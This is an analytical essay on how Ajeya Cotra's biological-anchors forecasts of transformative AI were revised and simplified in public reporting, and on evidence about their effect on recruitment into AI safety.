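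It is harder to tell from Karnofsky's wording how likely he thought all this was. He introduced explosive growth as "something that might happen, for better or worse", which claims only that it is possible. Later, when Klein asked whether people should simply not build such AI, he pointed to the economic incentives and said "I think this is coming", which sounds like a forecast. Earlier in the interview he had recommended putting probabilities on uncertain beliefs, partly because this lets a person take something very seriously while thinking it probably won't happen, but he gave no probability here.

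Klein asked Karnofsky whether the future would look pretty normal if transformative AI turned out to be impossible. Karnofsky said it would look a lot more normal, and that he would then move dramatically towards expecting stagnation, though climate change and pandemics would still matter a great deal.

The notes to the Ezra Klein Show episode, *Do we actually know how much good our charitable donations do?*, list Karnofsky's series and an economics paper by Charles Jones on growth among the works mentioned, but not Cotra's report. A listener who wanted to check the premise could, with some persistence, find her work through the series. Karnofsky also recommended two books about protecting the long-term future, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which was not yet out. A single interview is weak evidence of how often journalists cited Cotra, but it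 shows that her conclusion could reach the public without her name, as part of a larger story told by her employer.

### Why the estimate was easy to quote

For reporters writing that AI may soon transform the world, Cotra's estimate was easier to cite than the 2017 survey or Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 10%. It had a named author, a probability for any year, and a method that could be described in a sentence. A careful reporter would have had to explain the survey's inconsistent answers, and Karnofsky had not shown how he reached his figure.

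Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Open Philanthropy called the biological anchors report informal, although it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. He put the foundation's wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Like Klein, he took this as a reason to think the foundation wanted the right answer, because a funder that misjudges when transformative AI will arrive wastes its own money. But when one foundation supplies most of a field's money, many of the people best able to criticise its forecasts may also hope for its grants.

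The draft did not express an institutional view, so it was accurate to attribute its estimates to Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, but not to the foundation itself. Journalists would be tempted to credit the foundation because it sounds more authoritative than one analyst.

### The revision of August 2022

By early August 2022, Cotra had changed her mind, and anyone who still quoted 2050 as her median was out of date. This table compares her new probabilities with her old ones. Among the old figures, the one for 2036 is what she remembered giving, those for 2030 and 2050 come from the 2020 model, and the one for 2040 is a straight-line interpolation between the 2030 and 2050 figures.

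| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | about 28% | 50% |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% |

Cotra measured the size of the change in her forecast using the probability for 2036. Going from 15% to 35% multiplies the odds by about three, from 15:85 to 35:65. To justify that change, everything she had seen and thought of since 2020 would have to be about three times as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The same calculation for 2050 gives a factor of only about 1.7.

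She gave seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance.

The first was that a less capable system might be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If human developers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so she lowered her estimates of both the size of the model and the length of the tasks it must train on.

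Commenters criticised this step more than any other. One pointed out that human labour is not obviously what holds AI research back, because experiments need computers, and "the computers still only go as far as they go" however many people a lab replaces. If researchers' work takes half of a project's time and computers take the other half, replacing the researchers with something infinitely fast only doubles the pace. A tenfold speed-up requires that human work account for at least 90% of the time. Another commenter agreed that automated search would find small improvements to existing methods, but doubted that these would add up to an explosion. Cotra's first reason depends on her being right about this, and she gives no measurement of it in her post.

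Her second reason concerned efficient learning, the ability that in 2020 had led her to expect long training tasks. She had since seen little evidence that developers could train it cheaply. A language model that translates a sentence after seeing two examples did not impress her, since it already knows both languages and a bilingual person would catch on at once. She would have been impressed by a model that learned to play an unfamiliar video game decently in a few hours, or that wrote well after reading only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime. But she no longer thought the first transformative models needed this ability. A program that writes code can stay close to what it saw in training, and there is plenty of code to train on. Much of the reasoning behind a piece of code is also visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments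 behind it.

This is the old dispute over horizon length, and Cotra had moved towards expecting shorter tasks. Shifting weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one can by itself bring the forecast forward by several years.

Third, she gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models until they were about as large as a brain. For her short-horizon anchor, she had assumed an average of about 32 seconds before feedback, compared with one second for a language model, so the new anchor needs about a thirtieth of the computation. On her 2020 trends, accepting the new anchor brings the date forward by nearly four years.

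The fourth reason was that early success in AI could speed up later progress. If AI products earn a lot, companies will invest more in chips and research than the past trend suggests, and AI systems may take over some of the research before any of them is transformative. Cotra wrote that her forecasts of hardware, algorithms and spending, which strongly affect the date, had been simple trend lines that she "didn't put very much thought into". A commenter asked whether she still thought algorithms halved the required computation only every two and a half years, when the OpenAI study she had started from found 16 months for image recognition. Using 16 months in the middle case from 2020, and changing nothing else, moves its date from 2046 to about 2041.

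Fifth, progress in deep learning had not stalled. She had assumed in her model an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, so she had roughly expected two more years of progress, and seeing it raised her confidence only modestly.

Sixth, AI systems had improved on some benchmarks noticeably faster than forecasters predicted. She wasn't sure how much this should count. Her method was poor at near-term predictions, and she said using it to make them was like asking how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. One commenter noted that there were only four benchmarks, and that most of the surprise came from two where researchers had combined fairly simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation.

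The last reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to a little over nine. In the draft she had called the original figure optimistic. On her trends, the correction is equivalent to about two and a half years of progress.

The first four reasons, which she ranked as the most important, come mainly from rethinking the problem and from conversations with colleagues such as Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson. Only the fifth and sixth depend directly on what AI systems had done since 2020, so it would have been natural but wrong to report that she moved her date earlier mainly because of rapid AI progress. She described the changes as fairly gradual and said that no especially sharp shift had prompted the post.

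### Reasons for later dates, and two complaints

Cotra also gave some reasons to expect transformative AI later, though she found them much weaker. She was surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models, for example as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, or as coding tools that people liked better than those available at the time. She took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed, or harder to make useful. A commenter suggested that large companies were holding back for fear of a public-relations disaster. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, so the slow commercialization Cotra had cited did not last.

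The other consideration came from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained. It found that to make the best use of a computing budget, training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed it would grow more slowly. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 units of text per parameter. For the brain-sized model in Cotra's 2020 formula, which has 3e14 parameters, that ratio requires about 14 times as much data as the formula did, and so about 14 times as much computation.

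Several readers found it odd that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should make AI arrive later, since nobody has to use the new recipe. The effect depends on what one holds fixed. If a transformative model must be as large as a brain and train on the ideal amount of data for its size, the new rule raises the compute needed. If the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, a better recipe lowers the compute needed. Cotra's method fixes the size. One commenter thought this showed that she was relying too heavily on the comparison with brains, and I think most readers would agree that being able to train models with less compute sounds like a reason for earlier dates. Data may still run short, since another commenter cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion units of public text, far less than a brain-sized model would need under either rule.

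A different complaint was that the forecast leaves out politics. AI that could transform the economy would have to make decisions that managers and officials make now, and one commenter expected governments to intervene. States have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and chip factories are few, expensive and easy to find. If regulation delayed progress by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no regulation would look bad in hindsight. Others replied that governments would react too late, or would want the technology for themselves. Cotra had said in 2020 that she did not model outside events halting AI research. This is a reasonable choice for a funder's internal model, but a newspaper reader who sees "50% by 2040" cannot tell that the forecast largely sets politics aside.

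### Earlier, but hardly more certain this century

The revision greatly strengthened the claim that transformative AI might come soon, but added very little support for the claim that it will probably come by 2100. Cotra moved her 10% date from about 2032 to about 2026, and her 60% date from about 2064 to about 2050. But she also wrote that if she was wrong about most of the models that led her to expect transformative AI soonish, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would climb very slowly from 60% to 75%. The old forecast had already reached 78% by 2100, so the new median does not show that transformative AI this century had become much more likely.

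Readers noticed how sharply the new curve flattens. It adds 20 percentage points between 2030 and 2036 and another 15 by 2040, but only 10 in the 2040s. The increase also slows early on, from 10 points before 2026 to 5 between 2026 and 2030. One commenter thought the numbers would make more sense if the first 10% came in 2027 or 2028. Cotra accepted that further reflection would shift the numbers but defended the general shape. She argued that spending on the largest training runs was low and could rise quickly for a while. If that growth did not produce transformative AI, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s and could not keep increasing their budgets at the same pace. Another commenter accepted the slowdown but argued that nobody can be sure it will start right around 2040, and that this uncertainty should smooth the curve.

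Cotra called the exercise "kind of insane and stressful", expected her numbers to be volatile and said that a lot of the difference between people's stated dates was "messy psychological stuff". This volatility and subjectivity are acceptable in a personal forecast, but they make the figures less informative than they seem in print.

### A judgement in place of a model

The two forecasts also differ in how Cotra produced them, which a short news item could easily miss. In 2020 she published a model and its output, which happened to be close to her overall view. In 2022 she explained how her thinking about the inputs had changed, but her new probabilities were personal judgements, not the result of a new calculation. A reporter who wrote that a 169-page analysis of brains and computing costs pointed to 2040 would be attributing the 2022 estimate to the 2020 model.

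The new number was also more newsworthy because the forecast had moved by a decade in two years. Stein-Perlman had put the old and new dates in the title of his forum post. Much of the change came from the analyst correcting and rethinking her own work, though the change itself can look like evidence that transformative AI is approaching quickly.

Cotra acknowledged pressures on her forecast in both directions. People who revise a published forecast have a reason to change it too little, because a big change makes their earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines, which justified their choice of career and hers. Over two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early, though she thought nearly everyone outside her circle, including economists and machine-learning researchers,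 would say they were too early. She spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI progressed quickly, and admitted she was less curious about the sceptics than she perhaps should have been.

Cotra had not heard objections from both sides about equally, which matters more in a newspaper than on LessWrong. The forum's readers could see which way its members leaned and allow for it. A general reader would probably assume that an expert who moves her forecast earlier has heard roughly as many objections from one side as from the other.

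She expected the revision to change little in how the foundation spent its money. Earlier dates would in theory shift money from causes such as pandemics to AI risk, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find good grants for. She expected a larger effect on how she talked, and planned to be "more forceful and less sheepish about expressing urgency", for example when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. In a comment that appears to be hers, she agreed with a reader that forecasts were mostly useful to people already in the field for revealing other disagreements. For "more external people" she saw value in establishing that transformative AI really could come soon and that this wasn't a crazy thing to think, though her earlier estimate of a 15% chance by 2036 would have been enough for that.

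## How a probability distribution became a single year

Cotra's model gives a probability for every year, so anyone who quotes a single date from it has picked one point on a curve. The model puts the probability that a developer can afford to train a transformative model at about 17% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% is the probability that this doesn't happen this century.

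The year 2050 stands out only because it is near the median of Cotra's distribution. A LessWrong commenter who checked the model's output found that the most likely years were 2038 to 2045, each with a chance of just over 2%. Even if Cotra's distribution were exactly right, a prediction that transformative AI would arrive in 2050 itself would have about a 98% chance of being wrong.

### The versions side by side

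Some summaries of Cotra's 2020 forecast mention only one year. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an AISafety.info page for newcomers, gives a single figure for the forecast, a 50% chance by 2050. Shah (2020) summarised the draft forecast in detail for alignment researchers in *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors*, but an online bibliography lists his summary with an AI-generated abstract that reduces the conclusion to "AGI may appear around 2050".

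| Version | What arrives | Early figure | Even odds | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | AI that could raise growth to 20–30% a year | 18% by 2036 | about 2050 | 80% |
| Her spreadsheet | Affordable computation for a transformative model | 17% by 2036 | 2052 or 2053 | 78% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI in a looser sense, especially PASTA | more than 10% by 2036 | about 2055 | about 80% |
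| Astral Codex Ten, 2022 | Transformative AI, also called human-level AI | 10% by 2031 | 2052 | almost 80% |
| Stein-Perlman's title, 2022 | Transformative AI | none | 2050, revised to 2040 | none |
| *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* | Transformative AI, under a question about human-level AI | none | 2050 | none |
| Abstract of Shah | AGI | none | around 2050 | none |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AGI | none | the 2050s | none |

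Most of the numerical differences come from rounding. The curve crosses 50% in 2052 or 2053, depending on how one reads it. Cotra rounded down to 2050, and Karnofsky's 2055 looks like the same figure rounded up. Both roundings are reasonable, and the curve rises by little more than one percentage point a year at that stage, so the five-year gap amounts to about six points. The difference between 78% and 80% matters even less.

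Karnofsky's "more than 10%" for 2036 loses more information. Cotra's calculation supported 17%, which is more than 10%, but many readers will take the phrase to mean a little over 10% and so miss a good part of the early probability. The phrase also repeats the minimum Karnofsky had published in 2016, which Cotra's work was meant to check, so general readers got the old figure instead of her higher one.

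The spreadsheet also estimates when the necessary computation becomes affordable, not when the AI arrives. Cotra thought the reasons to expect AI later than that and the reasons to expect it sooner roughly cancelled out around the middle of the distribution. The small change from 2052 to 2050 therefore includes her judgement about what the model leaves out.

Karnofsky's account of Cotra's forecast is also easy to confuse with his own. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of predictions, records his own forecast with all three dates and the description "PASTA-like". A writer who confuses the two could cite him as giving a probability of either two-thirds or four-fifths for this century.

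The AISafety.info page quotes all three of Karnofsky's probabilities but only the median of Cotra's 2020 forecast, so lack of space is probably not why the rest of her distribution is missing. The page also attributes her 2022 revision to AI developments over the previous two years, but those were not her main reasons for it.

### From faster growth to PASTA to AGI

Cotra took her factor of ten from the Industrial Revolution. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, and a similar jump from today's 2–3% gives 20–30%. Her milestone is a system that could speed up growth that much if people used it everywhere it would be profitable, so such a system could exist for some time before anyone measured 20% growth.

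Karnofsky shifted the emphasis to PASTA, and other writers moved further from the original definition. Alexander's 2022 essay in Astral Codex Ten opens with Open Philanthropy asking Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, then gives her probabilities for transformative AI. He explained that transformative AI would probably have to be about as smart as humans. In 2026 he called the same forecast an AGI timeline. The bibliography that lists Shah's newsletter also has an abstract of the part of Cotra's report on dates. The abstract defines transformative AI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of tasks, and it mentions only "major social and economic changes", with no growth rate.

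This was partly excusable. Cotra told Filan that she had in mind a virtual human who could do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought training one would be enough to transform the economy, but probably not necessary. Her calculation therefore estimates the cost of training something close to AGI, even though she defines transformative AI by its effect on economic growth.

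The dates still aren't interchangeable. If a harder milestone can't happen until an easier one has, it can't come first, and its probability by any given year can't be higher. Using the harder milestone's date for the easier one therefore gives a date that is, if anything, too late, while doing the reverse gives one that is too early.

For PASTA, as Karnofsky had noted, the growth date probably errs late, because automated research has to come before the growth it causes.

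Whether 2050 is too early or too late as a date for AGI depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means a system that matches people at most cognitive work, whatever it costs to run, it could exist well before anything capable of speeding up growth tenfold, so the date would again be too late. If AGI means a system that can do everything a person can, the date may be too early, because Cotra's definition of transformative AI doesn't require that. Public discussion usually uses the looser definition, so calling her 2050 an AGI date will more often put AGI too late than too early. Using 2050 as the year when growth actually reaches 20% puts that growth too early, because companies would still need time to put the systems to work.

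A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the choice of milestone can matter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that what the tournament called advanced AI would exist by 2060. When their answers are interpolated between years, the chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists reaches 50% only in the 2070s. They gave a 1% chance that he would say so by 2030, and a 3% chance that developers would be able to obtain the computation for transformative AI by then. The 3% should be compared with the 8% from Cotra's model, because both concern computation.

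The same problem arises when someone tracks how Cotra's forecasts changed. In a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, also called *AI Timelines*, her median estimate was that AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years, or by about 2036. That is a different milestone from the one behind her earlier dates of 2050 and 2040, so the three dates don't form a single series. The move from 2050 to 2040 also came partly from a lower bar for how capable the AI would have to be.

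The label also affects whether the forecast looks refuted. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that a median around 2050 was still reasonable under Cotra's growth definition, and gave their own median as about 2045. Someone can hold that view and still expect AGI, in the looser sense, many years earlier.

### What the short versions left out

Cotra thought a reasonable person could put the median anywhere from about 2040 to about 2090. The red-team review of Karnofsky's post later highlighted this range. An early summary gives 2080 as the later end, perhaps because the draft was still changing. The red team initially swapped the two ends in its table, and a reader pointed out the mistake.

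This range of medians, from 2040 to 2090, shows how far the whole curve could move if somebody else chose sensible inputs, whereas the spread of the curve shows how uncertain Cotra remained about the date once she had chosen hers. A reader who sees only "about 2050" learns about neither kind of uncertainty. The range also isn't a formal confidence interval, so reporting it as "between 2040 and 2090 with 90% confidence" would be wrong.

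Writers who reported the weights on the anchors did not always copy them correctly. Alexander's six weights add up to 90% because he omits the 10% that Cotra set aside for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Epoch AI explained that 10%, but gave the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, the reverse of the weights in Alexander and the newsletter. Moving five percentage points from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon anchor would delay the median by about four years at most. Epoch AI's dates match everyone else's, so the discrepancy did not affect the headline forecast.

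Alexander's compute figures also differ from Cotra's. He gave 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 FLOP for the three horizon lengths, which are roughly the bottom ends of her bands. Her medians are 10 to 100 times higher. His dates are still correct because he quoted them from her results, but a reader who tried to rebuild the forecast from his compute figures would get dates several years too early.

The report's draft status was lost less noticeably. The AISafety.info page calls the work a report by Cotra for Open Philanthropy, which is accurate but sounds more finished than its actual title, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

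The shortest versions also dropped Cotra's warning, which Karnofsky's summary kept, that the model was probably too aggressive over the next few years, too conservative more than 50 years out and most useful in between. The two most persuasive figures are the 18% for 2036, which is near the early edge of that middle period, and the 80% for 2100, which is 80 years out and so falls outside it. Cotra called her view of the century figure "even more tentative and subject to revision" than her view of the median.

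The warning weakens the public case for transformative AI this century in one way and helps it in another. If the model is too conservative in its later years, the true chance by 2100 should be higher than the calculated one. But the curve doesn't show how much higher, so the size of the correction is a matter of judgement.

### One distribution, four sentences

A writer in 2020 could have described the forecast truthfully in any of these ways:

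- "There is almost a one-in-five chance within 16 years."
- "Transformative AI is 30 years away."
- "There is a four-in-five chance that it comes this century."
- "There is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't come this century."

The claim about 16 years is useful to a funder, a government planner or a student choosing a career. It supports the argument for preparing now, because a danger with nearly a 20% chance of arriving that soon deserves attention even if it will probably come later. It also relies on the part of the curve that Cotra thought was too high. Her own estimate, as she recalled in 2022, was about 15%.

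"30 years away" is the most misleading of the four, although it comes from the output Cotra trusted most. It makes a good headline and would appeal to an official who wants to deal with something else first, but it omits the chance of about 25% that the same curve gives within 20 years. It also goes out of date, since someone who copied the phrase in 2024 would be pointing to 2054.

"Four in five this century" suits general readers and Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century, which depends on transformative AI being likely within a long period, not in a particular decade. Readers can infer little about urgency from the phrase, since transformative AI arrives after 2036 in 61 of the 78 futures where it arrives by 2100.

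The sentence about AI not coming this century gives the same information as the one before it, but it suits a sceptic, or anyone arguing that a foundation shouldn't commit all its resources to AI. It draws attention to the futures in which people prepare for AI but don't live to see it.

All four are fair reports of the number, except that "30 years away" leaves out the uncertainty. But a reader who sees only one can't work out the others. "Four in five this century" is compatible with a 2% or a 45% chance by 2036, and those would justify very different plans. Giving the figures for both 2036 and 2100 would leave much less room for this kind of selection.

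### How medians exaggerate disagreement

Years later, LessWrong users argued over whether Cotra's 2050 had been a foolish forecast and whether Yudkowsky had done better. One commenter supposed that Yudkowsky's median in 2021 had been 2040. Cotra's model gave about 25% by that year, so the two forecasts would be 25% and 50% for the same date, a difference the commenter thought was close to nothing by the standards of AI forecasting. The commenter later retracted the comment, saying they had written it in annoyance. Another commenter, a friend of Cotra's, said that people's views look further apart when compared by median year than by probability for a fixed year.

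The forecasters' probability curves are shallow. When each year adds only one or two percentage points, a modest difference in probability moves the median by a decade or more. Medians of 2040 and 2050 then sound like conflicting predictions, although both forecasters think either date is quite possible.

A single outcome would also be only weak evidence about which forecaster had the better view. If transformative AI arrived by 2040, the forecaster who said 50% would have given that outcome twice as much probability as the one who said 25%. If it didn't, the second forecaster would have done better, having given that outcome a 75% probability when the first gave it 50%.

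A commenter in the same debate compared the forecast with life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about 30 more years, until 2020, and about 5% of such women died by age 67. Nobody would call her life expectancy a prediction that she would die in 2020.

Comparing probabilities can instead understate disagreement. The gap between a 2% and a 10% chance by some early date is only eight percentage points, but that fivefold difference could decide whether a foundation funds emergency work. People who expect very different dates may all give high probabilities for 2100. Some differences in medians do reflect large disagreements. In the 2023 dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Cotra, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for automating remote jobs, and their full distributions were also far apart.

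### Whether a single year was a fair summary

There is a good case for simplifying. Epoch AI counted more than 200 pages in the report, including the appendices, and supposed that few people had read it all. A newcomer deciding whether to take the subject seriously needs a number to start from. Rounding 2052 to 2050 was honest and lost nothing of value, since Cotra never claimed that much precision and recalled that her own probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" at the time.

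Reporting more numbers isn't always more faithful to a forecast, either. Epoch AI's table of published forecasts lists several probabilities and dates for each one. Its row for Karnofsky has 24% by 2030, though he had claimed only "more than 10%" by 2036. Its row for Cotra's 2022 forecast has 97% by 2100, though her own list of probabilities ended at 2050, with about 60%. These look like values from curves fitted to the few points each forecaster gave. The table is useful for comparison, but a reader could easily quote a figure from it that the forecaster never gave.

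One objection to the single year is that readers can't adjust it. A reader who has only "2050" can do little except average it with other dates or reject it. A reviewer commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that people who think data is the bottleneck could still use Cotra's framework to get a new date, by raising the training requirement and putting in their own trend for how fast data collection improves. The reviewer also thought it a mistake to average Cotra's output with dates from other methods, because the framework was the valuable part.

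Karnofsky valued the method for bounding the date and said it couldn't provide an answer like a single year. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he complained that readers of Yudkowsky's critique could easily get the wrong impression of the report. A friendly one-line summary could mislead readers just as easily, and they would have less reason to check it.

Rounding was harmless, and leaving out the anchors is reasonable in a short introduction. Changing the milestone is harder to defend, and leaving out the spread of dates saves little space. A writer could say that Cotra put the chance of AI able to speed up world economic growth tenfold at about 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and that she thought reasonable people could disagree by decades about the 50% date.

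## Evidence of effects on recruitment and public perception

People who presented Cotra's forecast to newcomers hoped it would lead some newcomers to work on AI risk. It is hard to tell whether it did. Several surveys asked people what had influenced them, but none separated the forecast from the blogs, courses and friends that introduced people to it. The most specific result is that five people named Karnofsky's blog as an influence.

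### What people said had drawn them in

Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on long-term risks, or seemed likely to, in 2020 and 2023. Eli Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel ran the 2020 survey, which was by invitation only and had 217 respondents, who answered between September and November. Cotra posted her draft in mid-September, so the answers provide almost no evidence of its effect. Rose thought that most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy had meant to concentrate on influences since mid-2017, but many respondents described older ones.

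The 2020 survey is still useful because it shows how much the answers depend on the question. Respondents first listed whatever had, since they became teenagers, increased the good they expected to do compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability, and picked the four most important items. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. When Rose compared the two methods, Open Philanthropy came first or second among people who had seen its name on the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unaided. Of 50 respondents he checked in detail, about a fifth had named one item among their top four but, after seeing the list, preferred another they hadn't named.

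Respondents gave all written work combined, including books and blogs, 20–30% of the credit they assigned to the listed items. When Rose also counted direct contact with particular people, the share for written work fell to about 15%, compared with roughly 30% for personal contact and 40% for organisations. A single report would therefore have had to be exceptionally influential to account for much recruitment.

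The 2023 survey covers the relevant period because it mainly recorded effects from 2020 to 2022. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the foundation's team that funds recruitment and training, gives results for 329 people who listed, without prompting, the four influences they thought most important to their current careers.

| Influence | Number who named it | Share |
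|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Cold Takes | 5 | 2% |

Five people out of 329 is 1.5%. The sample wasn't random, but if it had been, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 3.5%. The foundation's team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do recruitment themselves. The team also warned that people might have thought first of programmes the foundation paid for because the foundation was asking. The same concern applies to Cold Takes, whose author was the foundation's co-CEO when he wrote the series.

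The published table does not list Cotra's report. The smallest count in the table is five, and the team sorted the answers into categories by hand, so it could have left out a few mentions of the report or counted them under Open Philanthropy, which 14 people named. Cold Takes also covered many topics besides timelines, so Karnofsky's argument about growth or his writing on careers may have influenced people who credited the blog.

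The count probably misses some readers whom the forecast influenced indirectly. Someone who first saw Cotra's dates in the 80,000 Hours profile would naturally name 80,000 Hours. But that reader would have found the profile's other arguments even if Cotra had never written her report. The survey therefore gives a small number for direct influence but doesn't show how large the indirect influence could be.

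Young readers may also not have had time to appear in the survey. Respondents in 2020 said they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. A student who read Karnofsky's series at that age in 2021 would have been 22 in 2023 and might still have been choosing a career. The survey included some promising people at that stage, but it could not record what they decided later.

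Rose pointed out a more basic limitation of the 2020 survey: it consisted mainly of success stories. It captured very little about people who started towards this work and then gave up, or who would have started under other conditions. A reader who saw "about 2050", concluded that there was plenty of time and chose another career would not have received an invitation to the survey. Such surveys are therefore particularly poor at detecting harm from the forecast.

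The EA Survey, which polls the wider effective altruism movement, had about ten times as many respondents as Rose's survey. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, found in its report on the 2020 survey that average ratings of AI risk as a cause had risen since 2015, while those of global poverty had fallen. By the end of 2022, these two causes had the highest ratings. Ratings of AI risk had already been rising for five years before Cotra's draft, so a later rise is not evidence that the draft caused it. Individuals may not even have changed their minds, because people who cared most about poverty may have stopped answering the survey.

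### What AI researchers liked to read

Surveys of recruits depend on people's memories of what influenced them. Giving people something to read and recording their reactions is more direct. Gates and Burns (2022) tried this in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a pilot study of about 28 researchers chosen at random from those who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021.

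The researchers all received the same materials in the same order, about three and a half hours of reading or video. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI systems change as they grow rated highest. A talk by Vael Gates about researchers' views and an essay by Sam Bowman for people who work on language ranked next. Cotra's piece ranked second from last, above a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI.

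That piece was a 2021 essay on why AI systems might be hard to align with their developers' intended goals, not the biological anchors report. The only timeline material on the reading list was the first three pages of a document on AI timelines and risk projections from September 2022. It is marked "not rated", so the study has no result for it.

The written comments are more informative. Researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. Several disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fears, and wanted realistic rather than speculative material. Cotra's report might have appealed to these researchers because it has more calculation than most writing on AI risk, or it might have put them off because it depends on speculative comparisons with brains and evolution.

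The ranking is uncertain. One reader of the post checked the scores for liking and found a mean of 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2. If the two were equally popular, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 29% of the time. The fixed order may also have affected the scores. The three least popular items, by Carlsmith, Cotra and Paul Christiano, came one after another in the middle of the programme, so tiredness or a bad reaction to the first could have lowered the scores of the others. Gates also ran the study and wrote one of its most popular items, and participants could see who had written each item.

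A different reader pointed out that in any test of outreach material, people may prefer the pieces that require them to believe less. Some of the popular pieces said less about extinction, which may be why researchers liked them. Gates and Burns did not measure how much each piece changed anyone's view of the risk, so an unpopular essay could still change more minds than a popular one.

### Accounts from people in the field

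Epoch AI's guide to the report, written in May 2022, says that, anecdotally, the report's results had already informed work on AI governance. It adds that they had probably had a major influence on the views of many AI safety researchers. This is the clearest statement of influence from someone close to the field, but it names no decision or researcher. It also concerns people who already worked on AI, and changing their research priorities or how soon they expect trouble is different from bringing new people into the field.

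Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had become less hesitant to adopt views at least as worrying as those of Karnofsky, Cotra and others around Open Philanthropy. He meant views that give transformative AI more than a 50% chance within 30 years and put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century above 15%. His forecast for transformative AI was now about 20% by 2036, with a median around 2050 and a substantial chance of much later dates.

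Those dates are close to Cotra's original ones. Lifland's account shows that a careful reader used the views of the Open Philanthropy group as a reference point and moved towards them, but it does not show that the report caused the shift. He said that a breakthrough on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, had brought his dates forward. He was also still working out his views on the danger, which he said accounted for most of the uncertainty in his risk estimate.

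In the same discussion, another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's occasional overconfidence was evidence against the Open Philanthropy group's views. Lifland thought it was weak evidence, because he understood that Yudkowsky and his institute had done a lot to shape those views. If Yudkowsky did influence Open Philanthropy, asking a newcomer influenced by both to name a single source will give a misleading answer.

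The foundation's post on recruitment, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, includes several career stories, one of them from Adam Kaufman, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Kaufman knew from an early age that superintelligent AI would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime, so a forecast date might have persuaded him that the problem was urgent. Instead, he was persuaded by the continuing improvement of language models and by the friends he made in an AI safety reading group at Harvard. He credits that community, a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat, and an internship.

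Cotra appears in other stories, but more as a personal contact than as a forecaster. Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime. He got to know Cotra while he was an intern at Redwood, and she later offered him a job at the foundation. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, met Cotra and Karnofsky at a workshop in Berkeley in 2022, according to the fuller version of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The foundation's team chose these stories to illustrate the value of its grants, so they don't show how common each route was. They are consistent with Rose's finding that personal contact counted for about twice as much as reading.

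### How much the field has grown

The field has almost certainly grown, as we would expect if the public argument brought many people in. However, the published figures are a poor measure of how much it has grown.

In 2022 Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations working on AI safety, and estimated what share of each organisation's listed employees did this work. He warned that the result would be too low if the database lacked some organisations, and too high if it counted people twice or included some who had left, so he gave a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500.

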